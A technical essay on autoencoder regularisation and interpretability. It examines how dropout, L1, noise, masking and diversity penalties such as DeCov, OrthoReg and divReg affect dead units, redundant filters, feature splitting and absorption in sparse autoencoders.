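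The calculation of the variance still works, however, because the decoder remains linear. With dropout on ReLU units, the penalty is

λ Σᵢ ‖dᵢ‖² · (average of hᵢ² over the inputs)

A dead unit adds nothing to the dropout penalty, but the penalty alone doesn't push a useful unit's activation to zero. If one unit represents a feature of strength s, with a decoder vector of length one in the right direction, the best activation is s/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, a feature of strength 0.4 gets an activation of 0.2, whereas an L1 penalty on activations with the same λ reduces it to zero. On average, dropout on units shrinks activations in proportion and doesn't eliminate the weak ones.

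Training doesn't follow the average, though. It draws one mask at a time, and each mask pushes the weights in a different direction.

### How noise can silence a unit

Dropout noise is unusual in that it is larger for more active units and absent for silent ones. Srivastava and colleagues note that at θ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation equal to the activation itself. Weight updates are also noisy only for active units. When a unit fires and the mask keeps it, its update depends on which other units the mask keeps, whereas the weights of a unit that doesn't fire don't change.

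The two copies in the table above illustrate this if each has a decoder weight of 1 and an activation of 1/3, again the best value at θ = 0.5. When the mask keeps both, the reconstruction is too large by 1/3, and training pushes both activations down. When it keeps only one, the reconstruction is too small by 1/3, and training pushes that unit's activation up by the same amount. The pushes cancel on average, but several downward pushes in a row can carry a unit below zero. If it is then inactive on all inputs, nothing pushes it back up.

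Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, studied this kind of one-way movement in ordinary networks. In their simplest model, a unit's weight moves at random until it reaches zero, where it stays. If it starts at a distance a from zero and the learning rate is η, the probability that the unit is still alive at time t is

P(alive) = P(|Z| < a/√(ηt))

where Z is a normally distributed number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that 68% of units are alive at a certain time. With ten times the learning rate, only 25% would be alive at that time, and with a hundred times the learning rate only 8%. Given unlimited time, every unit dies. The model leaves out the gradient that keeps a useful unit active, so it fits best for units that contribute little.

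One test of this idea used a small network trained on 10,000 MNIST images. When each update kept only the noise, meaning the difference between the gradient for one example and the average over the whole dataset, about as many units died as in normal training. Far fewer died when this noise was replaced with random numbers added to all weights, including those of dead units, because the random changes could revive them. Many more died when random numbers were added only to the weights of live units. So the deaths depend on noise that stops when a unit falls silent, and dropout noise has this property.

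Other experiments used ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The number of dead units rose sharply early in training. With the Adam optimizer, more than 99% of the units that died were still dead at the end, compared with about 75% with gradient descent with momentum. More units died with higher learning rates and smaller batches, which make the updates noisier.

Stronger penalties on the weights, whether L1 or squared, also left more units dead. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues expected this, because when a penalty keeps activations close to zero, a smaller random push can kill a unit. Unlike an L1 penalty, a penalty on squared weights doesn't trap units at zero by itself, but it can apparently bring them close enough for noise to kill them.

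None of these experiments used dropout, so they support the explanation only indirectly. Two other observations fit it. First, Srivastava and colleagues recommend training dropout networks with 10 to 100 times the usual learning rate, because the noisy gradients partly cancel out, and high learning rates cause more units to die. Second, units in the small MNIST network stopped dying once the network fitted the data and the gradients vanished. With dropout, the gradients don't vanish even at the best solution, as the two copies show, so units can keep dying as long as training continues.

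If the explanation is right, noise that also reaches silent units should be less likely to leave them dead. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* describes autoencoders with noise added both before and after the nonlinearity. If a unit's pre-activation is −0.1 and the noise before the ReLU has a standard deviation of 0.1, the unit still fires about 16% of the time and gets a gradient each time.

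### Noise on the inputs

Noise on the inputs also affects silent units, and its effects differ from those of dropout on units. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders with 10,000 ReLU units to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones. They added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, represented either as pixels or as 256 numbers computed by another network. With more noise, the biases became more negative and fewer units fired on each input.

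When a ReLU unit's pre-activation is far below zero, noise can't make the unit fire and so doesn't affect the copy, whereas an active unit passes the noise on. It therefore helps if the pre-activation stays well below zero on most inputs and rises well above zero on the few where the unit is needed.

With input noise, the autoencoders became sparse without any dead units. Some units died later if training continued with Adam, but this didn't affect the reconstruction loss, and using other optimizers or larger batches prevented the deaths. Units also died when Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues trained with strong noise and then gradually removed it. They suggest that the clean data occupy a smaller region than the noisy data, which leaves some units with nothing to respond to. The unit in the four-pixel example that fires only on masked images would die for the same reason.

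They also compared noise with activation L1 and TopK on CIFAR-10 pixels. With all three methods, sparser autoencoders had more dead units. Dead units accounted for most of the sparsity under TopK, but only part of it under L1 and noise.

Input noise and dropout also affect copies differently. Two units with the same filter receive the same input noise, so dividing a feature between them leaves the total noise unchanged. Dropout masks are independent, so dividing the feature halves the variance they cause. In Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues' calculations, input noise adds a term to the loss that is large when two units pass on the same noise, which favors units that respond to different parts of the input. In their trained networks, the noise-driven changes in different units became less correlated as the training noise increased. The filters also looked more specialized, but the similarity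 between pairs of filters didn't confirm this. Filters from networks trained without noise look random, and random filters are already nearly perpendicular to one another.

### Masking words instead of units

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, randomly mask the language model's input text during training rather than the autoencoder's units. Each token has a 0.3 probability of being replaced with "...", and the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the language model's activations on the altered text. The penalty derived above doesn't apply, because every unit remains available and the autoencoder has to copy the altered activations, not the original ones.

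The method is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some cases of a general one. For example, a unit for words that begin with S may fail to fire on "snake" because a unit for "snake" already covers it. One fewer unit is then active, but anyone who reads the first unit as "begins with S" will be wrong about "snake". Narayanaswamy and colleagues argue that absorption arises because some features nearly always occur together, and that replacing tokens breaks up these combinations by changing the context of the remaining words.

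The autoencoders had 4,096 units and were trained on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Their design, Matryoshka BatchTopK, already reduces absorption by nesting smaller autoencoders inside larger ones. A higher score below means less absorption.

| Active units | Pythia, no masking | Pythia, masking | Gemma, no masking | Gemma, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
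| 40 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking helped most when few units were active. It improved every score on Pythia but lowered two of the four on Gemma, where absorption was already rare. Masking more tokens reduced absorption further but worsened reconstruction. On Pythia with 20 active units, masking half the tokens raised the absorption score to 89.6 (higher means less absorption) but lowered explained variance from 72.2% to 69.5%.

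Results on other tests were mixed. Classifiers that use only a few units did better with masking on Pythia at 20 and 40 active units, but slightly worse at 80. On Gemma they gained four points at 40 active units and changed little otherwise. Classifiers trained on one kind of text and tested on another improved by about 1.5% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma, though they still did worse than classifiers that used the language model's own activations. Narayanaswamy and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret. They also don't count dead units, and they leave it to later work to test whether the features are easier to label.

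## Redundant filters and what each penalty charges for a copy

Two filters are redundant if they are so similar in direction or activity that one adds almost nothing to the other. Dropout on hidden units favors such copies, as the earlier calculation showed. Some other penalties discourage copies by increasing the loss. Activation L1, the best-known way to make an autoencoder sparse, adds no extra penalty for an exact copy.

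### Similar weights and similar activity

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two filters:

cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) = wᵢ · wⱼ / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

The cosine similarity between two filters is 1 if they point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 0 if they are perpendicular. The correlation between two units' activations measures whether the units rise and fall together over a set of inputs.

The two measures can disagree widely. Suppose each picture has two pixels, where the first is always 1 and the second is 0, 0.5 or 1, equally often. Unit A has the filter (10, 1) and a bias of −10.5, while unit B has the filter (10, −1) and a bias of −9.5. Their filters have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but their activations have a correlation of −0.5 because A fires only when the second pixel is 1 and B only when it is 0. Conversely, the top-row and bottom-row filters in the four-pixel example have a cosine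 similarity of 0, but their activations would be identical if the two rows were identical in every picture and the biases were equal.

In work on language models, researchers mostly compare decoder vectors, which determine what a unit adds to the reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested how well decoder similarity predicts activation similarity in two autoencoders for GPT-2. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, it explained 87% of the variation in activation similarity. This supports comparing decoder vectors for close pairs, but it doesn't cover units that fire together and have dissimilar decoder vectors. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) adds two possible criteria to decoder and activation similarity, the effect on the model's output and the written explanation, and notes that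 all four can disagree.

The average over all pairs can also hide which units are redundant. Zhang and Wang (2026) tested hundreds of SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and found that the units with the largest share of the total activation were more redundant and harder to interpret than the rest.

### Copies, neighbours and special cases

Filters can resemble each other for several reasons, and deleting one of them is not always harmless.

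| Relation | Example | Cosine of filters | Active together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | the same pen stroke twice | 1 | always |
| Shifted copies | a pen stroke, and the same stroke a few pixels to the right | often near 0 | seldom |
| Correlated but distinct features | the bar and the stem of a handwritten 7 | near 0 | often |
| General feature and special case | "starts with S" and "short" | varies | whenever the special case occurs, unless absorption intervenes |

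Only an exact copy of a filter is certain to be unnecessary. A shifted copy can still be needed, even if it looks like a duplicate when the filters are displayed together. For example, a vertical line one pixel wide shares no pixels with the same line shifted one pixel to the right. Each filter is tied to its own pixels, so the network needs both filters to draw the line in both places.

Correlated features can become redundant filters if the autoencoder has to be too sparse. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this with five perpendicular artificial features, an average of two active at a time. One of the five tends to occur with each of the others. An autoencoder that could use two units per input recovered all five. When it could use an average of only 1.8, training moved it away from the correct solution, and the decoder vectors for the other four features each took on some of the shared one. In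 a larger test with 50 features, an autoencoder that used 5 units where 11 features were active had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. Mixing the features therefore lowered the reconstruction loss.

### What each penalty charges

Suppose a ReLU unit has activation h and a decoder vector d of length one, so it adds hd to the reconstruction. Two units that each add hd/2 can replace it. If both keep the decoder vector d, each needs half the original filter and bias, which gives it an activation of h/2. The L1 penalty on activations is unchanged because the two activations sum to h, as they also do in an uneven split such as 0.9h and 0.1h. However, the number of active units rises from one to two.

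Penalties on the weights need a separate calculation, because the encoder and the decoder can share the reduction. Multiply the filter, the bias and the decoder vector of each new unit by 1/√2. Each activation becomes h/√2, and each contribution becomes

(h/√2)(d/√2) = hd/2

After the split, each squared weight is half its original size, so the sum of squared weights over both units is unchanged. The sum of absolute weights grows by a factor of √2, because each one shrinks only to 1/√2 of its original size. For a unit with one encoder weight and one decoder weight, both equal to 1, the squared weights still add up to 2 after the split, but the sum of the absolute weights rises from 2 to 2.83.

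| Penalty | Charge for two units relative to one |
|---|---|
| Activation L1, with decoder vectors of fixed length | 1 |
| Squared weights, encoder and decoder | 1 |
| Weight L1, encoder and decoder | √2, about 1.41 |
| Number of active units (L0), or places under TopK | 2 |
| Dropout on units | 1/2 |

The ratios for weight penalties change if the penalty covers only the encoder and the decoder vectors have a fixed length. Replacing a filter with two copies whose encoder weights are half as large then leaves the L1 weight penalty unchanged but halves the squared-weight penalty, so the squared penalty favors copies.

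Sparse activations alone therefore don't remove copies. Duplicating every unit of an L1 autoencoder and halving the filters and biases gives the same reconstruction and the same penalty. Raising λ wouldn't help, because it increases the penalty on a single unit and on its two halved copies by the same amount. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists too little sparsity pressure among the causes of duplicated features. That explanation makes sense for a penalty on the number of active units, but not for an L1 penalty on activations when the copies are exact.

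*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) claims the opposite, that L1 suppresses a redundant copy because the copy adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction. This would be true if the copy's activation were added to the original's. But the reconstruction would then be too strong, and training would reduce the activations until their sum was right again, after which the copy would no longer add to the penalty. L1 does favour one of two units when their decoder vectors differ, as explained earlier, but this advantage shrinks towards zero as the vectors become parallel.

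Some observations in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) are consistent with how these penalties treat copies. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders whose penalty counts active units, some autoencoders had between 10 and 100 units with a decoder cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one they checked, every such neighbour was dead on more than 250 million tokens. They suspect that one unit of each pair died during training because this lowered the count. An L1 autoencoder for Inception-v1, an image classifier, had a sizeable share of units with very close neighbours, and they point out that L1 does little to discourage duplicates. This comparison is suggestive but not a controlled test, because the two autoencoders were trained on different kinds of networks.

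### Counting distinct filters

With hundreds of filters, one needs a rule for deciding how many are really different. Ayinde and Zurada (2017), in *Nonredundant Sparse Feature Extraction using Autoencoders with Receptive Fields Clustering*, group similar filters as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder for 200 passes over the data, and treat each filter as a cluster of its own.
2. Compute the correlation between the weights of each pair of filters. This is the cosine similarity after subtracting each filter's average weight.
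3. Merge the two most similar clusters if the average similarity between their members is above a threshold τ, and repeat until no pair qualifies.
4. Replace each cluster with its average filter, and train the smaller autoencoder for another 200 passes.

The number of distinct filters is the number of clusters, which depends on τ even in simple cases. Suppose three filters point at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and each has an average weight of zero. Neighbours have a similarity of 0.87, and the outer two have a similarity of 0.5. With τ at 0.8, one pair merges, but the remaining filter has an average similarity of only 0.68 to that pair, so there are two clusters. With τ at 0.6, all three filters merge into one cluster.

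On MNIST, an autoencoder with 200 units had about 174 distinct filters with the similarity threshold τ at 7 and 125 with τ at 6, so a small change in the threshold nearly tripled the number of redundant filters, from about 26 to 75. These thresholds don't match the formula, because a correlation can't exceed 1 and no filters should merge with τ at 6 or 7. Ayinde and Zurada must have scaled the similarity in some way they don't describe, and without the scale readers can't tell how similar two filters had to be to count as redundant.

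Their classification results are easier to interpret. After further training with labels, a classifier with 200 units in its first layer recognized 97.7% of test digits, and one with 174 recognized 97.8%. With two layers of 1,000 units, clustering kept 844 in the first and 272 in the second, and accuracy rose from 96.9% to 98.1%. The smaller networks are therefore large enough for the task, but the removed filters weren't necessarily copies, because the remaining ones could change during the training with labels.

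The ordinary autoencoder in these experiments had two penalties, neither of which clearly discourages duplicate filters. One applied to squared weights. The other applied to the gap between each unit's average activation and a target, which two identical units can meet as easily as one.

### Feature splitting and absorption

In SAEs for language models, exact copies are less of a concern than units that overlap in meaning. In feature splitting, one unit of a small autoencoder corresponds to several more specific units in a larger one. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a unit for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into units for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

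In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting with a task that has clear answers. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read that letter from the model's activations. Then they looked for SAE units that also detected the letter. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, two units shared the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Chanin and colleagues count this as a split if adding another unit to a small classifier raises its F1 score by more than 0.03. For L, the second unit raised the score by about 0.08, and each later unit raised it by less than 0.01.

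Absorption is harder to notice. Another of the autoencoders had a unit that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a unit for "short" fired instead. The "short" unit's decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main unit's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off affected the model's answer much more than switching off any other unit. The effect disappeared once the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its contribution, which is good evidence that the unit had taken over the general feature.

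The sparsity penalty explains why. Let the orthogonal unit vectors f₁ and f₂ be the directions for "starts with S" and "short", so f₁ is present whenever f₂ is. Without absorption, two units fire on "short", each with an activation of 1. With absorption, the "short" unit has the decoder vector f₁ + f₂, and the "starts with S" unit doesn't fire. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases.

Suppose f₁ appears alone on 20% of inputs and with f₂ on another 5%, as in one of Chanin and colleagues' artificial datasets. The average sum of activations is 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it. Their proof allows decoder vectors of any length, which exaggerates the gain. If the length must be one, the absorbing unit needs an activation of √2 and the average is 0.27, so absorption still lowers the L1 penalty. It lowers a penalty on the number of active units even more, since only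 one unit fires on "short" instead of two.

The two measures of redundancy disagree in this example too. The decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.71, but the units never fire together, and their activations correlate at −0.11. In Gemma, the "short" unit's cosine with the probe direction was only 0.12, so a search for similar decoder vectors would probably miss the overlap as well. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a penalty against splitting and absorption, relies on decoder similarity to find the units to correct.

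Chanin and colleagues measure absorption on words whose first letter the probe identifies correctly. The absorption rate is the share of these words for which all the main units for the letter are inactive and a single other unit, at least slightly aligned with the probe, clearly has the largest effect on the answer. The rate was higher in wider and sparser autoencoders. Absorption occurred in all the autoencoders they tested on language models, including hundreds of public ones, whether they used L1, TopK or JumpReLU.

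They consider the rate an underestimate because it excludes cases where several units absorb a feature together or the main unit still fires weakly. The main unit can be expected to fire weakly when the general feature varies in strength. In an artificial example, its activation fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when the specific feature was present, and to zero when the general feature was also a little weaker than usual.

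### Larger autoencoders combine features

Leask and colleagues define canonical units as a unique, complete list of features that can't be divided further. To test whether a large enough SAE would find them, they moved units between autoencoders of different sizes.

In one experiment, units from a GPT-2 autoencoder with 1,536 units were added one at a time to an autoencoder with 768. Units whose decoder cosine similarity to every unit in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7 mostly improved the reconstruction, so they represented something the smaller autoencoder had missed. There were 657 of these, including one for the phrase "make sure". More similar units tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the combined autoencoder then added the same information twice. By this rule, the other 879 units overlapped with the original 768.

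Many of the overlapping units combined several features. With three colours and three shapes, six units can describe every combination, but two have to fire for a blue square. With nine units, one for each combination, only one has to fire. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) argues that activation L1 pushes autoencoders towards combined units. For two perpendicular features of strength 1, separate units add 2 to the sum of activations, while a combined unit with a decoder vector of length one adds only 1.41. The combined units are also partly redundant, since "blue square" and "blue circle" have a decoder cosine of 0.5.

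Leask and colleagues tried to split such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 units. It broke a unit for Einstein into parts such as science, famous people and Germany. Given a description of the parts, a language model picked the right unit out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the original units can clearly be broken down, but almost half of the variance remains unexplained. The parts could also depend on the second autoencoder's size and sparsity.

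### Different seeds give different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the units of two TopK autoencoders one to one to maximize average cosine similarity. A unit counted as shared if matching by filter and matching by decoder vector gave it the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 42% on Pythia 160M, with 32,768 units, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 units. Even across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the units in any one had no match in the other eight.

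The unmatched units were harder to describe on average, but some had very accurate descriptions. One fired on articles and other common words in legal text, and its explanation scored 0.91 out of 1. A single training run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find.

Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty learned more similar features across runs than TopK autoencoders did, even at similar sparsity. But two runs can learn the same overlapping features, so similarity between runs is not evidence against redundancy.

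*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that units which fail to reappear with a new seed contribute little individually but together cover low-dimensional regions that do reappear. For example, if a feature varies evenly in all directions of a plane, different runs can learn different sets of directions that describe the plane equally well. Comparing single units would then show a mismatch, even though the runs represent the same plane.

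### Many units along one curve

Some features are continuous. In language models, the activations for days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and those for ages and temperatures lie on curves. These shapes are called feature manifolds. An autoencoder can represent a circle with a few units that fire in changing proportions, or it can tile it with many units that each respond to a short arc.

An L1 penalty on activations can favour tiling a circle with many similar units. If n decoder vectors of length one are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, a point midway between two neighbours needs equal activations from both, which add up to 1/cos(180°/n). This sum is 1.41 with 4 units, 1.08 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. Each additional unit lowers the penalty a little, even at 24 units, where neighbouring decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.97. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments with L1, the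 loss on a circle kept falling until there were dozens of units.

Common manifolds could use up units that would otherwise represent rare features. In one simulation, a single manifold used so many of 100 million units that the autoencoder represented only 3 million features. This happens only if the loss on the manifold falls slowly as units are added, which depends on the manifold's shape. When the points also varied in strength, between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from additional units after about two per dimension.

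The bias may explain the difference. A unit with a filter of length one and a bias of −0.9 responds to inputs of strength 1 within 26 degrees of its direction, to inputs of strength 2 within 63 degrees, and to no inputs of strength 0.5. No fixed bias keeps this range of angles narrow at every strength. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic than fixed strength, and leave open whether tiling is a serious problem in practice.

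Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found a mixture of the two solutions, which they call dilution. Many units fire at each point on the manifold, and only some of them are specific to a region. Comparing decoder vectors wasn't enough to find the units that belonged together, so they also looked at which units tended to fire together or exclude one another. They suggest that much of the disagreement between seeds comes from different, equally valid ways of covering the same manifold.

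### When a split is a finer description

Zhang and Wang argue that each layer of a model has an appropriate number of concepts. If an autoencoder has more units than that, the extra ones must either stay dead or duplicate others. This would give the two faults the same cause, but it assumes that there is one right level of detail. Leask and colleagues doubt this and recommend choosing the size of the autoencoder to suit the task.

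Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a problem in itself. Separate units for uppercase and lowercase L are easy to find and label, and someone studying capitalization would prefer them to a single unit. A reader of Till's post similarly argued that splitting features too finely may be better than mixing unrelated features in one unit, because researchers can still use the pieces to trace how a model computes something. The reader conceded that unlimited splitting would be useless, since an autoencoder with a separate unit for every possible input could reconstruct them all without explaining anything.

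Till replied that splitting can also lose features. If an autoencoder uses its units for common combinations, rarer features may not appear in any unit, and regrouping the units would not recover them. The defence of splitting also depends on the split units together covering the whole feature. The two units for L cover what one general unit would, but a "starts with S" unit that does not activate on "short" leaves a gap.

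## Diversity penalties and the comparison of filters on MNIST

A diversity penalty raises the loss when units resemble one another. In 2019, Ayinde and colleagues compared such a penalty with L1 and dropout and printed the resulting filters side by side. Their paper is mainly about classification accuracy, and they don't spell out why diversity should make filters easier to read than sparsity does. The argument would have to run something like this:

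1. Training with a sparsity penalty or dropout leaves some filters dead and others duplicated.
2. A diversity penalty prevents both faults.
3. Filters that differ from one another are easier to read.
4. So a diversity penalty gives more legible filters than a sparsity penalty or dropout.

The first premise holds up best, although it is misleading about duplicates.

### Duplicates have other causes

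Dead filters do turn up with both methods. An L1 penalty can push a unit to zero and leave it there, and Park and colleagues found black squares after training with dropout. Duplicates turn up as well. Ayinde (2019), in *Receptive fields optimization in deep learning*, a doctoral dissertation, shows near-identical filters in sparse autoencoders trained on handwritten digits and on photographs of faces. For merging the MNIST filters, the caption gives a similarity threshold of 0.6, where Ayinde and Zurada's earlier paper had an impossible 6, so the paper may simply have lost a decimal point. (The dissertation still has a threshold of 16 for another dataset, so some doubt about the scale remains.)

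But sparsity may not be the cause of these duplicates. Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada (2019), in *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks*, trained ordinary classifiers on MNIST and counted redundant filters by a similar clustering method. The set-up they describe has no sparsity penalty or dropout, yet the number of redundant filters grew almost linearly with the number of units per layer and also grew with the number of layers. With 1,000 units per layer, sigmoid units were more prone to redundancy than ReLU units. Duplicates therefore seem to come largely from having more units than the task needs, and dropping the L1 penalty wouldn't get rid of them.

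### How DeCov, OrthoReg and divReg work

Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, penalize units whose activations vary together. Let μᵢ be the average activation of unit i over a batch of training examples. The covariance of two units is

Cᵢⱼ = average of (hᵢ − μᵢ)(hⱼ − μⱼ)

Their penalty, DeCov, is the sum of the squared covariances over all pairs of units:

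DeCov = Σ Cᵢⱼ²

The penalty squares the covariance between two units, so the loss rises both when they fire together (positive covariance) and when they take turns firing (negative covariance).

OrthoReg, which Rodríguez, Gonzàlez and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations*, compares the filters instead. This is cheaper because it doesn't involve the data. For a classifier with three hidden layers, they count roughly a fifth as many operations with OrthoReg as with DeCov. The simplest version adds up the squared cosine similarities of all pairs of filters:

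Σ cos²(wᵢ, wⱼ)

This sum is lowest when all filters are perpendicular, so it also acts on filters that point in opposite directions. Rodríguez and colleagues suspected that such pairs are useful, and a classifier trained on MNIST did indeed make fewer errors when they penalized only similar filters. The version of OrthoReg that does this is

2 Σ log(1 + e^(10(cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) − 1)))

The factor of 2 is there because they count each pair twice.

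Ayinde and colleagues returned to the squared cosine but added a threshold τ. Their penalty is

divReg = Σ mᵢⱼ cos²(wᵢ, wⱼ)

where mᵢⱼ is 1 if the cosine is at least τ in absolute value, and 0 otherwise. They multiply the sum by 10 before adding it to the loss. The threshold leaves room for some overlap between features. Their example is an image classifier with one feature for cars and another for trucks, both of which may need to draw on a feature for wheels.

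Here is what each formula gives for three pairs of filters:

| Cosine of the two filters | Squared cosine | OrthoReg | divReg, τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0 |
| −0.9 | 0.81 | almost 0 | 0.81 |

Filters with a cosine of 0.9 are 26 degrees apart. divReg adds 8.1 to the loss for such a pair, so training increases the angle between them. At 66 degrees the cosine falls below 0.4, and the penalty drops abruptly from 0.16 to zero. If the reconstruction loss then pulls the filters back together, the angle will probably hover around 66 degrees. Filters with a cosine of 0.3 are 73 degrees apart, so divReg has no effect on them.

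The divReg penalty can't separate exact copies by itself. It changes with the angle θ between two filters at a rate of −sin 2θ, which is −0.78 at 26 degrees but zero at zero degrees. Two identical filters therefore stay at the penalty's maximum until something else, such as a difference between their decoder vectors, moves them apart. Since the weights start out random, this probably matters little in practice.

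Opposite filters are more of a concern because divReg penalizes a pair of them as heavily as two near-copies. A ReLU autoencoder needs both filters to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, as Sun and colleagues found in language models.

### What the penalties do to a dead unit

A dead unit adds nothing to the DeCov penalty. Its activation is always zero, so hᵢ − μᵢ and its covariance with every other unit are also zero. Suppose two identical units have an activation of 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest. Their covariance is 0.25, which adds 0.0625 to the penalty. If one of them dies, that contribution falls to zero, just as it would if the two had learned unrelated features. DeCov also can't revive the dead unit, because the ReLU blocks the gradient.

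As with activation L1, the network can lower the DeCov penalty just by scaling down its activations. Halving all activations divides every covariance by 4 and the penalty by 16. Cogswell and colleagues note that DeCov reaches its minimum when all the weights are zero. In *WLD-Reg*, Laakom, Raitoharju and colleagues (2023) criticize DeCov for allowing this rescaling.

OrthoReg and divReg depend only on the weights, so they can move a silent unit's filter if it is similar enough to another filter. In the four-pixel example, a unit with the filter (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) and a bias of −1.2 never fires. If a penalty turned this filter to (0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35), which has about the same length, the weighted sum on an all-white picture would be 1.4, enough to overcome the bias, and the unit would fire. But the penalties don't change the bias, and they turn the filter away from other filters without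 turning it towards anything in the data, so the unit revives only by chance. If its filter has a cosine between −0.4 and 0.4 with every other filter, divReg at τ = 0.4 doesn't move it.

The second premise also has a problem with duplicates, because units with different filters can have the same activations. Laakom and colleagues give this as their reason for penalizing activations. An example is easy to construct on MNIST, where some pixels are black in every picture. If two units have the same bias and the filters (0.6, 0.8, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.8, −0.7), and the third pixel is always black, their activations are the same on every picture. The cosine between the filters is 0.34, so divReg doesn't penalize them.

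Training could plausibly produce such pairs, because the reconstruction loss doesn't act on the weights of these black pixels. A diversity penalty could separate two filters that show the same pen stroke by filling their borders with opposite patterns of noise, without making the reconstruction worse. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it might explain why some filters trained with these penalties look noisy.

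The penalty that Laakom and colleagues propose compares each pair of units by averaging e^(−γ|hᵢ − hⱼ|) over the inputs, where γ is a constant. The average reaches its maximum of 1 when the two activations are always equal, so two dead units get the highest possible penalty, whereas DeCov gives them none. But two healthy sparse units get nearly the same penalty as two dead ones. If each fires on a different 1% of inputs, both are at zero on the other 98%, so the average is at least 0.98. Laakom and colleagues designed the penalty for the last hidden layer of image classifiers, and in an autoencoder it would probably work against sparsity.

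### The filters from 2019

Ayinde and colleagues trained autoencoders on the raw pixels of MNIST, with 256 ReLU units in the encoder and 784 sigmoid units in the output layer. The initial weights came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.003. The researchers compared four methods:

- L1 with a strength of 0.0001
- dropout at a rate of 0.5
- OrthoReg with the constant 10, as in the formula above
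- divReg with τ = 0.4

They printed the first 150 filters from each autoencoder. They report "some dead filters" with L1 and dropout, and they describe the OrthoReg filters as noisy compared with those from divReg. They give no measurements for the autoencoders, not even the reconstruction error.

It is therefore hard to say how large the difference was. A blank square doesn't prove that a unit is dead, and the paper has no count of units that never fired. The figure omits the other 106 filters of each autoencoder, so one can't count all the blank squares. It also has no panel for an autoencoder trained without any of these methods. If plain training leaves no dead filters either, then divReg only avoided causing them and didn't prevent them, so the result supports a weaker claim than the second premise.

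The comparison also used only one setting for each method. A weaker L1 penalty or a lower dropout rate might have left fewer dead filters. Ayinde and colleagues chose divReg's factor of 10 by experiment, but they don't mention tuning the other methods for the autoencoder or give the overall strength of its OrthoReg penalty.

Ayinde and colleagues may have applied OrthoReg too strongly. Rodríguez and colleagues used it to reduce the error of a 110-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 from 6.55% to 6.29%. When Ayinde and colleagues added it to a different classifier on the same dataset, the error rose from 6.8% to 11.2%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it rose from 26.8% to 33.2%. If their OrthoReg settings caused these increases, overly strong settings may also explain the noisy autoencoder filters.

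The paper mentions only one autoencoder per method, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of what the pictures show. The only people who judged the filters were the researchers who invented divReg. A fairer test would take few resources. It would need several autoencoders per method, tuned to similar reconstruction errors, a count of the units that never fire on the training images, and raters who don't know which method produced which filter.

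It isn't clear whether the L1 penalty applied to the weights or to the activations, which are a layer's outputs. Keras, the software library that Ayinde and colleagues used, can penalize either, according to its documentation on Gemfury. The paper gives a "decay parameter", a term people normally use for weights. But its comparison of errors groups L1 with dropout, which acts on activations, and groups L2, the penalty on squared weights, with OrthoReg and divReg. Ayinde's dissertation also calls the same network a sparse autoencoder, which usually means one with sparse activations. The paper links to code for divReg, which might settle the question.

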